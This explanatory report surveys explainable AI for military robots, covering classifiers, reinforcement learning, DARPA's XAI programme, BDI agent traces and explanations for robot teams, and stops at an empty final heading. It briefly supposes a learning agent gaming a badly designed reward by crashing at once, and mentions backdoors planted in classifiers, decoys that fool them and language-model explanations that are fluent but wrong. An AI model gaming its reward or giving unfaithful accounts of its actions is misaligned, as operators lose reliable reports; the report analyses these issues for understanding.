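# Explainable AI in military robots: multi-agent architectures, drone video review and accountability

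## Military robots, machine learning and the demand for explanations

A military robot is an uncrewed vehicle that armed forces use in the air, on land or at sea, controlled remotely by a person or by software. A drone is a military robot that flies. Military robots carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, watch enemy positions and strike targets. Many now run software built with machine learning, in which a computer derives its own rules from examples or trial and error instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such software often works well, but people cannot easily find out why it produced a given result. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods for explaining to people why an AI system produced an output or took an action. The US military funded a large early research programme on XAI because soldiers have to judge when to rely on a machine.

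### Remote control, automated functions and autonomous weapons

An operator steers most military robots by remote control. In Ukraine, the usual example is the first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the crew for one such drone hitting one target at three to six people, including the pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike.

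Other robots perform a single function, such as navigation, on their own, while people can still make every decision about whom to attack. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026), a news report of 2 December, describes how soldiers of a Ukrainian brigade and the company TENCORE tested an AI navigation system on a ground robot during a combat mission. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* appears to describe the same mission and gives its length as nearly 20 kilometres.

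An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators believe AI chose the final target of a small Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. If they are right, the drone is a likely example of such a weapon.

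States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The US definition, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is based on the operator's role rather than the technology's sophistication (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which should engage only targets that an operator has selected. Their software may still find, track, identify and rank possible targets, and even time the shot.

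A weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group" for it to attack, such as one particular formation of tanks. A model of tank does not count as such a group, so an operator who launches a munition at whatever tanks of that model it comes across is using an autonomous weapon, even if the hardware is identical.

A human "in the loop" must approve each action, a human "on the loop" can step in to stop it, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. The Department of Defense counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous because it can engage targets without further human input. CSIS would also include command software that picks targets and assigns drones to them.

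### How a neural network labels an image

The software that recognises a tank in a drone's video is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training. A camera image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products in many different combinations, and sets negative sums to zero. The next layer does the same to the results with its own weights, and so on through dozens of layers.

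The network's last layer produces one score for each label it can give. Suppose the only labels are "tank", "truck" and "bus", with scores of 4, 2 and 1. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into shares that add up to one. It raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. For "tank" this gives 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4 + 2.7), or 0.84. The operator's screen then shows "tank, 84%".

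Training sets the network's weights, which start as random numbers, so its first labels are useless. A training program feeds the network thousands or millions of images that people have already labelled and measures how far its output is from the right answer. For every weight, the program calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It then shifts each weight a little in that direction and moves on to the next images.

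The confidence figure is one label's share of a total that must add up to one across the available labels, even if the image shows a tractor and "tractor" is not on the list. A figure of 0.84 does not guarantee that 84 of 100 such labels are right. Only a test on images with known contents can establish that, and only for similar images.

People cannot read the reasons for an image classifier's output from its weights. ResNet-101, a widely used classifier, has more than 40 million of them. That many weights are hard to inspect, but the larger problem is that no single weight stands for anything a person would recognise, such as "has a turret". The network's response to turrets is spread over many weights, each of which also helps it recognise other things, and the effect of any one depends on the values that reach it from earlier layers. An engineer can print out every multiplication behind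 "tank, 84%" and still not know whether the gun barrel, the tracks or the muddy field made the difference. A system like this, whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose reasons they cannot read from its workings, is called a black box.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

A robot has to act as well as produce labels. An agent is a robot or program that takes in information and chooses actions to pursue goals. Several agents that act in the same setting and affect one another's results form a multi-agent system. For example, four drones that divide a search area between them form a multi-agent system because if one turns back with a low battery, the best routes for the other three change.

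Programmers can write an agent's rules by hand, or they can use reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward that the designer chooses. A ground robot in a simulator might get 10 points for reaching its destination, lose 1 point for each minute on the way and lose 5 for a crash, which ends the run. Over many thousands of runs, the training program adjusts the agent's weights so that actions that led to higher totals become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that links each observation to an action.

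With these numbers, a 20-minute trip earns 10 points and loses 20, for a total of minus 10, while an immediate crash loses only 5, so training would favour crashing at once. A designer would catch a mistake this crude within minutes, but subtler ones can go unnoticed until the robot meets a situation that the simulator lacked. This is one reason to want to know what an agent has learned as well as how well it scores.

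Learned policies are harder to explain than image labels, because an agent may turn left now for a reward several minutes away, and its network contains no written plan to consult. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on explanations for such agents, called it impossible to understand directly how the deep network of any reasonably complex agent maps observations to actions.

### Transparency, interpretability, explanation and predictability

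People debating the use of AI in military robots tend to confuse four terms. Transparency means that people can see how a system works, and interpretability means that they can understand it. An explanation is an account given to someone of why the system did what it did. Predictability means that people know what the system will do.

At a fork in the road, a patrol robot might follow a single rule, drawing a random number and going left if it is even. Anyone can see and understand the rule, and the robot can truthfully explain its turn by displaying the number it drew. But nobody can predict the turn. The design is deliberately unpredictable because an enemy who could predict patrols could ambush them.

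If a neural network picks the road instead, and the manufacturer publishes every weight, the robot is as transparent as before but no longer interpretable. It may well be more predictable. If it took the wider road in each of a thousand test runs, soldiers can reasonably expect it to do the same on similar roads, even if they have no idea why. A second program could display "left road safer" after every left turn without having access to the network's calculations. The soldiers would then have an explanation, but it might be false. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually caused the output, rather than only sounding plausible.

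Official documents do not always distinguish between these notions. The Department of Defense wants the technology and data behind weapons with autonomous functions to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Read literally, this means that personnel must be able to explain the technology. A weapon that generates no explanations could meet that requirement if its engineers and operators understood it well enough.

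### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The most organised demand for explanations came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the US military. DARPA formulated its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. The aims in DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* were to create models that people could understand better without much loss of accuracy, and to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Trust has to be appropriate because a user who trusts a system more, including when it is wrong, is worse off.

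DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One was the intelligence analyst, who gets recommendations from software that sifts huge amounts of imagery and other data, and must weed out the software's frequent false alarms. Helping analysts called for work on classifiers. The other was the operator who sends out autonomous vehicles and has to decide which tasks to give them next time, which called for work on reinforcement learning.

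Explanation was an old subject in AI by then. Early systems reasoned by explicit logical steps and could print a trace of them, but Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, observed that a summary of a system's inner workings had not met users' needs. They described three strategies for the newer, opaque models:

- Deep explanation modifies a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or trains a second network to generate explanations.
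- Interpretable models replace the network with something more structured, such as a model of causes and effects.
- Model induction leaves the black box closed, varies its inputs, watches the outputs and fits a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

Each strategy has a drawback. The simpler model in the third strategy, for instance, is an approximation, and it can match the black box's outputs while misrepresenting how the black box reached them. Gunning and Aha also saw a tension between performance and explainability. They placed deep learning at one end, as the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) at the other. Their well-known graph of this trade-off is "notional", meaning that it illustrates an expectation and does not plot measurements.

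Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. The plan was to compare people who worked with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, or a standard system that could not produce explanations. Researchers were to measure whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, performed their task better, and trusted the system when they should.

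Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides from July 2021, drew lessons from user studies with 12,700 participants. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make people do worse. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases. Letting users give the system advice raised their trust well beyond what explanations achieved alone.

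These are modest conclusions for a four-year programme, and the slides give no effect sizes. About 10,800 of the participants did the experiments unsupervised on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, so the lessons probably come more from online recruits than from trained operators. Individual teams were cautious too. Druce and colleagues concluded that explanations must fit their scenario closely, and Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021), in *Explaining autonomous drones*, reported only a small teaching effect from explanations given after a drone's decision.

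The slides are more specific about benefits to developers. One technique checked whether a classifier relied on the same kind of visual evidence as it had in training, and corrected some of its mistakes. This raised accuracy on a set of aircraft images from 87.5% to 88.9%. Another tool helped people find "backdoors", hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a classifier to make it fail on cue. As of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than automated detectors.

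### The rules on attack

Unlike users of a film recommender, military users must follow the law of war, which gives them a further reason to care about why a machine reached its conclusion. The law sets three rules for attacks. Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

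"Tank, 84%" is evidence about the first of these and may help with verification under the third. It contains no information about who lives in the house beside the tank or what would be gained by destroying it.

### Autonomy at the end of 2026

CSIS estimated in mid-2026 that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Most of these drones still depend on a link to an operator. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link, the drone usually drifts off course or crashes. Both armies therefore have a strong motive to move functions onto the drone itself. Automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine.

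The extent of full autonomy is less clear. CSIS first states that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything from planning to strike by itself, though Russia's V2U comes closest. Later in the same paper, it states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". Evidence since then favours the second statement, at least for target selection. Ruberry (2026), relaying the New York Times in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reported that experts believe the Zaporizhzhia deaths were the first that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. In early December, Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia had struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets with no operator.

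The United States is reorganising around the same technology. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In the autumn, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the Pentagon had set deadlines for establishing it.

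## How a layered robot architecture produces an explanation

Engineers who write about explainable robots use "layer" in two senses. In a robot's control system, one layer turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, another plans, and another moves the vehicle. An explanation of what the robot did can also have layers, with a short reason at the top and raw data at the bottom. The explanation can contain only what the control layers have stored, so the robot's design limits what anyone can later learn about what it did.

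Suppose a small reconnaissance drone is surveying a road under orders to stay unseen. Its image classifier reports a vehicle ahead with a score of 0.87. The designers set the threshold for acting on such a report at 0.80, so the drone turns back. The operator, who expected pictures of the whole road, asks why it turned back.

### Layers of control

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes a common arrangement with two main parts. A control system runs the fast feedback loops, such as those that keep a drone level in a gust. A "rational agent" makes the slower choices, such as which goal to pursue next. If engineers combined both in one large mathematical model, they would find it hard to extract a high-level account of why the system made a decision. Separate decision code is also easier to read and reuse.

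Control systems work with numbers and this kind of agent reasons with statements, so the two parts need a translator. A control system may store the drone's exact coordinates, while the agent needs only a statement of whether the drone is reasonably close to its route. Dennis and colleagues call the translator an abstraction engine. In the example, it compares 0.87 with 0.80 and passes the agent the statement "vehicle present".

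### Three layers of explanation, six recipients

*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, with colleagues at IBM and the US Army Research Laboratory, 2019) presents the best-known scheme for layering explanations in military operations. The US Army and the UK Ministry of Defence funded the work. The paper concerns coalitions in which soldiers rely on other countries' military sensors and software, which they may never have used before.

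The bottom layer, traceability, links the explanation to the model's internal states, so that the explanation is not purely a story made up afterwards. The middle layer, justification, relates features of the input to the output in terms people understand. The top layer, assurance, refers to the policies the system has to follow, to give people confidence that it does the right thing in general. For the drone, traceability would include the video frame, the score and the parts of the image that raised the score. Justification would connect those parts to the label "vehicle", and assurance would refer to the order to stay unseen.

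The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army researchers enhance AI critical to Soldier-machine teamwork* (2020) describes explanations that range from high-level rationales to lower-level detail about how the software reached its decision. A reader would normally start with the high-level rationales.

How far down a person needs to go depends on that person's job. Preece and Cerutti list six kinds of recipient, which in the drone's case might be:

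- creators, such as the company that trained the classifier;
- operators, here the drone's crew;
- executors, who make a decision based on the output, such as a commander who sends a convoy down another road;
- decision subjects, whom the decision affects, such as the soldiers in the convoy;
- data subjects, whose personal data went into training, such as people visible in the training images;
- examiners, such as auditors or investigators.

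The proposal is to combine all three layers in one "explanation object" from which each recipient can take the parts they need. The crew might read one sentence, while the company's engineers examine the frame and the model's internal states. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), an earlier paper from the same research group, had argued that these communities want different things from an explanation and that the literature barely represented users. In war, the decision subjects may also include the enemy, and nobody intends to give the enemy an explanation.

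Preece and Cerutti illustrate the scheme with surveillance cameras in a marketplace. Software detects what looks like a sudden outbreak of violence. The system then fetches recent sound recordings from the same place, which contain rhythmic chanting. Together, the video and sound suggest a harmless local dance. Traceability would show which movements and sounds mattered, justification would explain why they indicate a dance, and assurance would show that the system had evaluated both the harmless and the aggressive interpretations.

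In the version of the story the paper discusses most, however, the software cannot recognise the dance and refers the case to someone who knows the region. That person then makes the crucial inference, and the middle layer of the explanation object stays empty unless they write the inference down. The scheme specifies what an explanation should contain but not how a robot would generate the contents, and the paper includes no experiment.

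### The cycle of a BDI agent

One established way to generate explanations is to build the robot's decision-making part as a BDI agent, named after its beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are statements about the world stored in a database, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing and the plans it has adopted to achieve them.

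Programmers write the plans in advance. As Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, set out formally, a plan has three parts: an event that triggers it, a condition that must hold, and a series of steps. The drone might have these plans among others:

| Plan | Trigger | Condition | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | New goal: photograph the next stretch of road | No vehicle present | Fly to the next checkpoint |
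| Avoid | New belief: vehicle present | Orders are to stay unseen | Adopt the goal "be out of sight" |
| Withdraw | New goal: be out of sight | The route back is clear | Turn back |

The agent runs through a short cycle many times. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, give the version used by Gwendolen, a programming language for such agents:

1. Pick one intention from the queue.
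2. Find the plans whose trigger matches it and whose condition holds.
3. Choose one of them, by default the one that comes first in the program.
4. Carry out the next step, which may add or remove a belief, adopt a goal or perform an action.
5. Read the sensors and queue an update for anything that has changed.

The drone's detection arrives in step 5. In the next cycle, the agent adds the belief "vehicle present", which creates a new intention that has no plan yet. In the second cycle, the agent finds that Avoid matches, checks the orders and adopts the goal "be out of sight". In the third, it finds Withdraw and turns the drone around. This process takes at least three cycles. If the agent is also dealing with a low battery, it alternates between the two, and the events that led to the turn are scattered through the log.

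### Walking back through the trace

To answer "why?", the software needs a trace, a stored record of what happened in each cycle. Koeman and colleagues adapted a debugging tool to record when the agent creates or selects an intention, finds that a plan's condition holds, selects a plan, performs an action, or changes a belief or goal. Storing these events slows the agent much less than saving its full state at every step, and still allows the software to reconstruct that state later.

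The explainer then works backwards. For each type of event, a rule specifies which earlier event counts as the reason, and the explainer looks for the most recent match. For the drone, the search goes like this:

1. Why did the drone turn back? The agent had selected the plan Withdraw, which contains that action.
2. Why Withdraw? The route back was clear, and the agent had adopted the goal "be out of sight".
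3. Why that goal? The agent had selected the plan Avoid, which contains it.
4. Why Avoid? The orders were to stay unseen, and the agent had just added the belief "vehicle present".
5. Why that belief? It came from perception.

Each intention has an identification number, which stops the explainer from selecting a plan that belonged to the battery problem. A small dictionary turns program code into English, so "enactRoute(route2, t2)" becomes "enact route2 with target t2".

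An explanation built this way is faithful to the agent's program, because it consists of the events that made the program act. But it stops at the sensor report. For a belief that came from perception, the rule returns only the word "percept", so the explainer has no access to whatever in the image produced 0.87.

By default, the software also gives only part of the chain, stopping once it has given the reason for selecting a plan or creating an intention. The user can click to see more. The drone's operator would first read that the drone turned back because the route was clear and the goal was to be out of sight, and would read about the vehicle only after more clicks.

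Wang and colleagues found that people preferred explanations that gave the key circumstances behind a robot's action. They asked 33 people from academic institutions to imagine a kitchen robot doing something unexpected, such as opening the dishwasher before fetching the cups, and to rate the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the key circumstances averaged 4.38, compared with 3.88 for a long list of the robot's current beliefs and 1.59 for naming only the high-level goal. These ratings are opinions about written kitchen scenarios, but the gap is large. An explanation such as "I turned back because there is a vehicle ahead and my orders are to stay unseen" fits the kind that people preferred.

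The more the robot's behaviour surprised the same respondents, the more likely they were to want an explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore programmed a robot to store, for each action, the set of actions a user would expect next. If the next action is not in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. This saves a user at home from hearing the same explanation about the dishwasher every day. On a reconnaissance drone it could be a hazard, because the sets contain actions but not the reasons for them. After explaining why it turned back at one checkpoint, the drone could turn back at the next for a different reason and send no explanation.

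People also tend to ask why a robot did one thing instead of another. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) uses the alternative named in the question to filter the reasons given. The method finds the point in the agent's tree of goals and plans where the two options diverge, and removes every reason that applies equally to both. In an example about an agent that fetches coffee, the question "why did you get your own staff card?" produces six reasons. Adding "instead of a colleague's" leaves two: the agent had its own card, and it preferred using that one.

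Suppose the drone can also hide by climbing into low cloud. If an operator asked why it turned back instead of climbing, it would answer that there was no low cloud and that the route back was clear. It would leave out the vehicle, which explains why the drone hid but not how it chose to hide. To learn about the vehicle, the operator would have to ask why the drone hid at all.

Neither method has had much testing for this purpose. Koeman and colleagues tried theirs on tutorial programs and on software that guides an uncrewed aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. The aircraft's developers considered the explanations useful for expert users, but there was no formal evaluation, and the prototype could not answer "why not?" questions. Winikoff ran a study with people and found some evidence that they preferred contrastive answers, but full explanations had no clear benefit over none and did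 worse in some situations.

### What each layer logs

The agent's trace is one of several records that the drone would need to keep. A log of the turn might contain the following:

| Part of the drone | What it logs | Question the entry helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and classifier | Frame 8,114, the region of the image, "vehicle", 0.87 | What did the camera see? |
| Abstraction engine | 0.87 is above 0.80; add "vehicle present" | Why did the software treat it as a vehicle? |
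| BDI agent | Avoid selected, goal adopted, Withdraw selected | Why did the drone turn back? |
| Movement control | New heading, bank angle, motor speeds | Did it carry out the turn properly? |

The operator would normally see one line, "Turned back: vehicle on the road ahead, and orders are to stay unseen." That line comes entirely from the agent's row. If the "vehicle" was a haystack, the line is misleading even though it describes the agent's reasoning accurately. To discover the mistake, someone has to open the first row and look at the picture. All four parts also need a common clock, or some other way to match their entries, because otherwise nobody can tell which of thousands of frames caused the turn.

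### From a score of 0.87 to a firm belief

The classifier outputs a score, but an ordinary BDI agent either holds a belief or doesn't. If the threshold is 0.8, scores of 0.81 and 0.99 both add the belief "vehicle present", while 0.79 adds no belief. The agent then treats the vehicle's presence as certain in its plans, trace and explanation.

The loss grows when a plan depends on several beliefs. For example, a plan might require three vehicles to be present before the agent reports a convoy, and the classifier might score each vehicle at 0.87. The agent then holds three firm beliefs and sends its report. If the scores were accurate probabilities and the errors independent, the chance that all three vehicles were real would be 0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.66. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) uses this product rule to calculate the uncertainty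 in a robot's whole picture of a scene.

The probabilities may well be inaccurate. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), a network for detecting whether images contained a vehicle gave scores too close to zero and one. Engineers can correct such scores with test images, but *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, warns that the correction often fails when conditions differ from those in the test. The scores may then be too high or too low, and the error can vary with the object's type and size.

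A fixed threshold can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained a detector on one collection of driving images, set its thresholds on similar images and tested it on another collection. The detector's errors were mainly missed objects, which are the hardest errors for a trace-based explainer to handle. If fog lowers the score of a real vehicle to 0.74, the agent adds no belief and selects no plan, so its trace contains no event to explain. An investigator could find out why the drone flew on only if the classifier also logged scores below the threshold.

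Formal proofs about the agent have the same limit. Dennis and colleagues use model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of the agent's code with every combination of incoming reports. This could prove that the drone's agent never continues along the road while it believes a vehicle is present, but not that the drone never flies towards a vehicle. They state that the guarantee covers the agent's decisions and not their effects in the world, and they consider a guarantee about the real world unattainable.

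The easiest fix is to store the score and threshold with the belief and include them in the message: "Turned back: possible vehicle ahead (score 0.87, threshold 0.80)." The operator can then see that the score was fairly close to the threshold. The decision itself doesn't improve, because the robot still plans as if the vehicle were certain to be there.

Other designs pass the uncertainty on to the planner. *Probabilistic Agent Programs*, from around the turn of the century, lets an agent act on uncertain conditions. In one of its examples, an image-processing agent identifies an enemy vehicle as a T-72 tank with a probability of 60 to 70%. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* attaches a probability to each statement and makes the robot gather more information when its confidence is too low, typically below 0.7. With that setting, the drone would still have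 turned back immediately at 0.87. A designer who wanted a second look would have to raise the threshold to, say, 0.90, and the drone would then spend longer near real vehicles.

*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) gives the planner a small set of likely situations whose combined probability reaches a chosen confidence level. At a level of 0.95, the drone's planner would have to consider both "vehicle" (0.87) and "no vehicle" (0.13). At 0.85, it would again consider only "vehicle". The software assigns these probabilities and they may be wrong, so the set is not guaranteed to include the true situation.

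### Four designs

Four papers combine these components in different ways. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) presents a template for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. *HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2024) joins a reasoning system to an ordinary robot controller. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each part of a robot its own explainer. *Explainable AI-Enhanced Supervisory Control for Robust Multi-Agent Robotic Systems* (Pirayeshshirazinezhad and Fathi, 2025) puts a rule-based supervisor in charge of spacecraft flying in formation.

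| Design | Source of the explanation | Test platform | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract architecture | A BDI agent and an explainer that receive all the robot's data | None; worked example of a nuclear inspection rover | No measurements |
| HARMONIC | Readable traces from the reasoning layer | Simulated ground vehicle and drone in an apartment | Demonstration only |
| HEXAR | A selector that picks one of several specialised explainers | Real home-assistance robot, 180 questions | 93% of explanations accurate, against 66% and 67% for two alternatives |
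| Supervisory control | Explicit rules for changing phase, plus forecasts of energy use and error | Simulated spacecraft and underwater vehicles | 21.7% less error and 81.4% less energy than a standard controller |

The results in the last column are not comparable. Only HEXAR's figures measure explanations.

Luckcuck and colleagues' abstract architecture restricts neural networks to narrow jobs such as classifying images and gives all high-level decisions to a BDI agent. Every other component has to send its data to the agent and the explainer, because if part of the robot works separately from the components that decide and explain, its behaviour will be hard to explain. To avoid a bottleneck, two components may exchange data directly, but only if the explainer gets a copy.

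The most interesting feature is a dry run, in which the explainer has the agent evaluate an instruction without carrying it out. An inspector could ask the rover "why can't you go to Waypoint X?" and might learn that the waypoint is closer to a waste drum than the rules allow. Before a military mission, an inspector could likewise ask a drone why it can't fly over a hospital. If the dry run found nothing to prevent the flight, the inspector would discover the missing rule before the drone took off. The dry run would require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle, and Luckcuck and colleagues had not built it.

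**HARMONIC.** The upper, "strategic" layer of Oruganti and colleagues' system reasons with a hand-built world model of 9,000 concepts and a dictionary of about 25,000 word meanings. The lower, "tactical" layer uses behaviour trees, branching sets of checks and actions in which safety branches take priority. In the demonstration, a man called Danny asks a ground vehicle and a drone to find his lost keys. *Explaining Explaining*, by Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, shows the panels that a user can watch during the search. They display how each robot interpreted Danny's words, what is on its agenda and why it asks where he last saw the keys. Each robot has its own panels, so a viewer still has to work out what the two did as a team.

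The panels leave out everything that relies on machine learning, including what controls the robots' movements and how they search a space. Nirenburg and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody needs a robot to explain exactly how it extends its arm. That is reasonable for arm movements but less so for recognition. In the drone example, a panel could show that the robot had registered a vehicle and decided to hide, but not why it mistook the haystack for a vehicle, which is what the operator would most need to know.

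In HEXAR, Love and colleagues gave a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, a separate explainer for each of five functions. The speech explainer fills in a fixed template. The pizza recommendation explainer uses LIME, which ranks the inputs that mattered most to a decision. When the robot asks people for help, a causal model identifies what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Language models explain the robot's plans and its navigation. When a user asks a question, a selector first checks whether the plan was invalid or a function failed. If so, it picks the matching explainer. If not, a language model picks one based on the question.

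The test used 20 situations, such as an obstacle in the way or a robot still plugged into its charger. Each had three versions of the task and three wordings of the question, for a total of 180 cases. One alternative to HEXAR gave all the logs to a single language model. It found the true cause in 73% of cases, compared with 97% for HEXAR. The other alternative ran all five explainers and merged their answers. It found the true cause in 92% of cases, but 32% of its explanations included something false, compared with 7% of HEXAR's. For example, when the robot had stayed put because it was charging, the merged answer gave the right reason but added a mistake in the plan that hadn't happened. Longer explanations were worse because they brought in parts of the robot that had nothing to do with the problem.

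HEXAR chose the right explainer 179 times out of 180, but the test was fairly favorable to it. The researchers had set up each situation to have a known cause, and three of them graded the answers without knowing which system had produced each one. They did not study users. The drone's turn would be a harder case, since no function failed and the plan was valid. The selector would have to infer from "why did you turn back?" whether to use the planner's explainer or the classifier's. If it then used a language model to write the answer, the answer could also be fluent but wrong about the real cause.

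**Supervisory control.** A timed automaton is a list of modes with clocks and explicit rules for moving between them. Pirayeshshirazinezhad and Fathi use one to take two spacecraft that together form an X-ray telescope through phases such as stabilising, lining up and observing. An auditor can read the rule for every change of phase. A drone's rule might be "Leave Survey for Return if the vehicle score has been at least 0.80 for two seconds." The rule states the score threshold explicitly, and its two-second condition prevents a single bad frame from turning the drone around.

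The other source of explanations is a neural network that selects the controller's settings and predicts the resulting energy use and error. A planner can use these predictions to know what to expect, but this is closer to predictability than to explanation, because the network's output includes no reason for its selection. The readable rules also depend on the network's outputs. For example, the spacecraft leave the lining-up phase when a clock passes a duration that the network predicted. The designers limited that duration to 72 seconds in the training data, yet the 99th percentile of the network's predictions was 129 seconds. An auditor could confirm that the rule had worked as written and still not know why the network had predicted such a long duration.

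The reductions in error and energy use come from comparing two methods of steering a spacecraft, both with settings that a network predicted. They don't measure whether explanations help anyone. The underwater vehicles used neither the supervisor nor the network, so that test shows only that the steering method also works in water.

### Jamming, deception and small computers

Three of these designs come from civilian robotics: nuclear inspection, help in the home and a space telescope partly funded by NASA. HARMONIC has a military connection, since the US Office of Naval Research supported the team's work on explanation and the team planned to apply it to ship maintenance next. But its demonstration was a search for keys in a simulated apartment. None of the four groups tested their design against an opponent.

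Preece and Cerutti say a war would be different because the enemy would contest the radio spectrum and try to deceive algorithms. Situations would also change quickly, there would be little real training data, and soldiers at the edge of the network would have limited connections and computing power.

Jamming can delay an explanation. If it leaves the drone with a link of 10 kilobits per second, a 100-character sentence takes less than a tenth of a second to send, while a 100-kilobyte compressed image takes 80 seconds. The layered explanation object helps because the drone can send the top layer at once and keep the rest until the link improves or it lands. Until then, the operator would have to act on a sentence about a vehicle without the picture needed to check it. If the link fails completely, the explanation can only be used for review afterwards, and only if the drone returns with its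 log intact. Jamming can also corrupt the data that go into an explanation. A drone that has lost satellite navigation may give the correct reason for a turn but report that it turned at a bridge it was never near.

An enemy can deceive the drone at the step where a score becomes a belief. If a plywood truck parked by the road gets a score of 0.87, it can turn the drone away, and the trace will accurately record why. Preece and Cerutti want neural networks to pass their uncertainty on to reasoning software partly because an enemy can exploit systems like these. However, a good decoy may get a high score with little apparent uncertainty. Checking against another kind of sensor, as with the sound recordings from the marketplace, gives the enemy more to fake. If the enemy captures the drone, a detailed log containing the rule and the threshold can show them how to build the next decoy.

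Some explainers need much more computing power than others. HEXAR took an average of 1.73 seconds per answer, using a language model with 14 billion weights on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. That is modest hardware for a desktop computer but a lot for a small drone, which also has to run its classifier. Searching back through a BDI trace takes only a series of look-ups, and filling in a template takes even less computation. A designer could therefore have the drone store events and send short template messages in flight, and run the language models on a computer on the ground.

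## Explaining the behaviour of a team of robots

An operator may not be able to find out why a team of robots acted as it did, even if every robot can explain its own actions. Suppose three reconnaissance drones, A, B and C, are searching a valley, and each leaves a site to another drone if that drone is closer. A skips a bridge because B is closer, and B skips it because C is closer. C also skips it, because the last position it received for A, now 40 seconds old, put A closest, so no drone photographs the bridge. Each log contains a sensible reason for that drone to skip the bridge, but no log contains a decision that the whole team should skip it, because no drone made that decision.

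Partial views like C's are normal in robot teams. In the simulated air battles of *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each aircraft has information only about its two closest opponents and the nearest friendly aircraft. An explanation built from one aircraft's inputs could not include a third opponent, even if that opponent decided the battle.

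Joint plans cause a different problem, because the reason for one robot's action may lie in another robot's situation. If C hovers over a ridge for ten minutes, its trace may show only the goal of holding position. The real reason could be that A is behind the ridge and needs C to relay its radio signal.

*Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess) develops separate explanation methods for centralised and decentralised teams, noting that most research on explaining reinforcement learning deals with single agents. In a centralised team, one program chooses every robot's action, so its records can include the joint plan. In a decentralised team, the robots decide separately, and nobody has such a record unless engineers arrange for one.

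One remedy is to merge the robots' explanations. *A Decentralized Multilevel Agent Based Explainable Model for Fleet Management* (Tchappi, Mboula and colleagues, 2022) describes a model, tried in a small scenario, that arranges drones in nested groups and combines their explanations at each level, so that a user can read about one drone or the whole fleet. For the bridge, a merged explanation might read "A, B and C each left the bridge to a closer drone". This would show the contradiction but not the old message that caused it.

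### Splitting a choice into reward components

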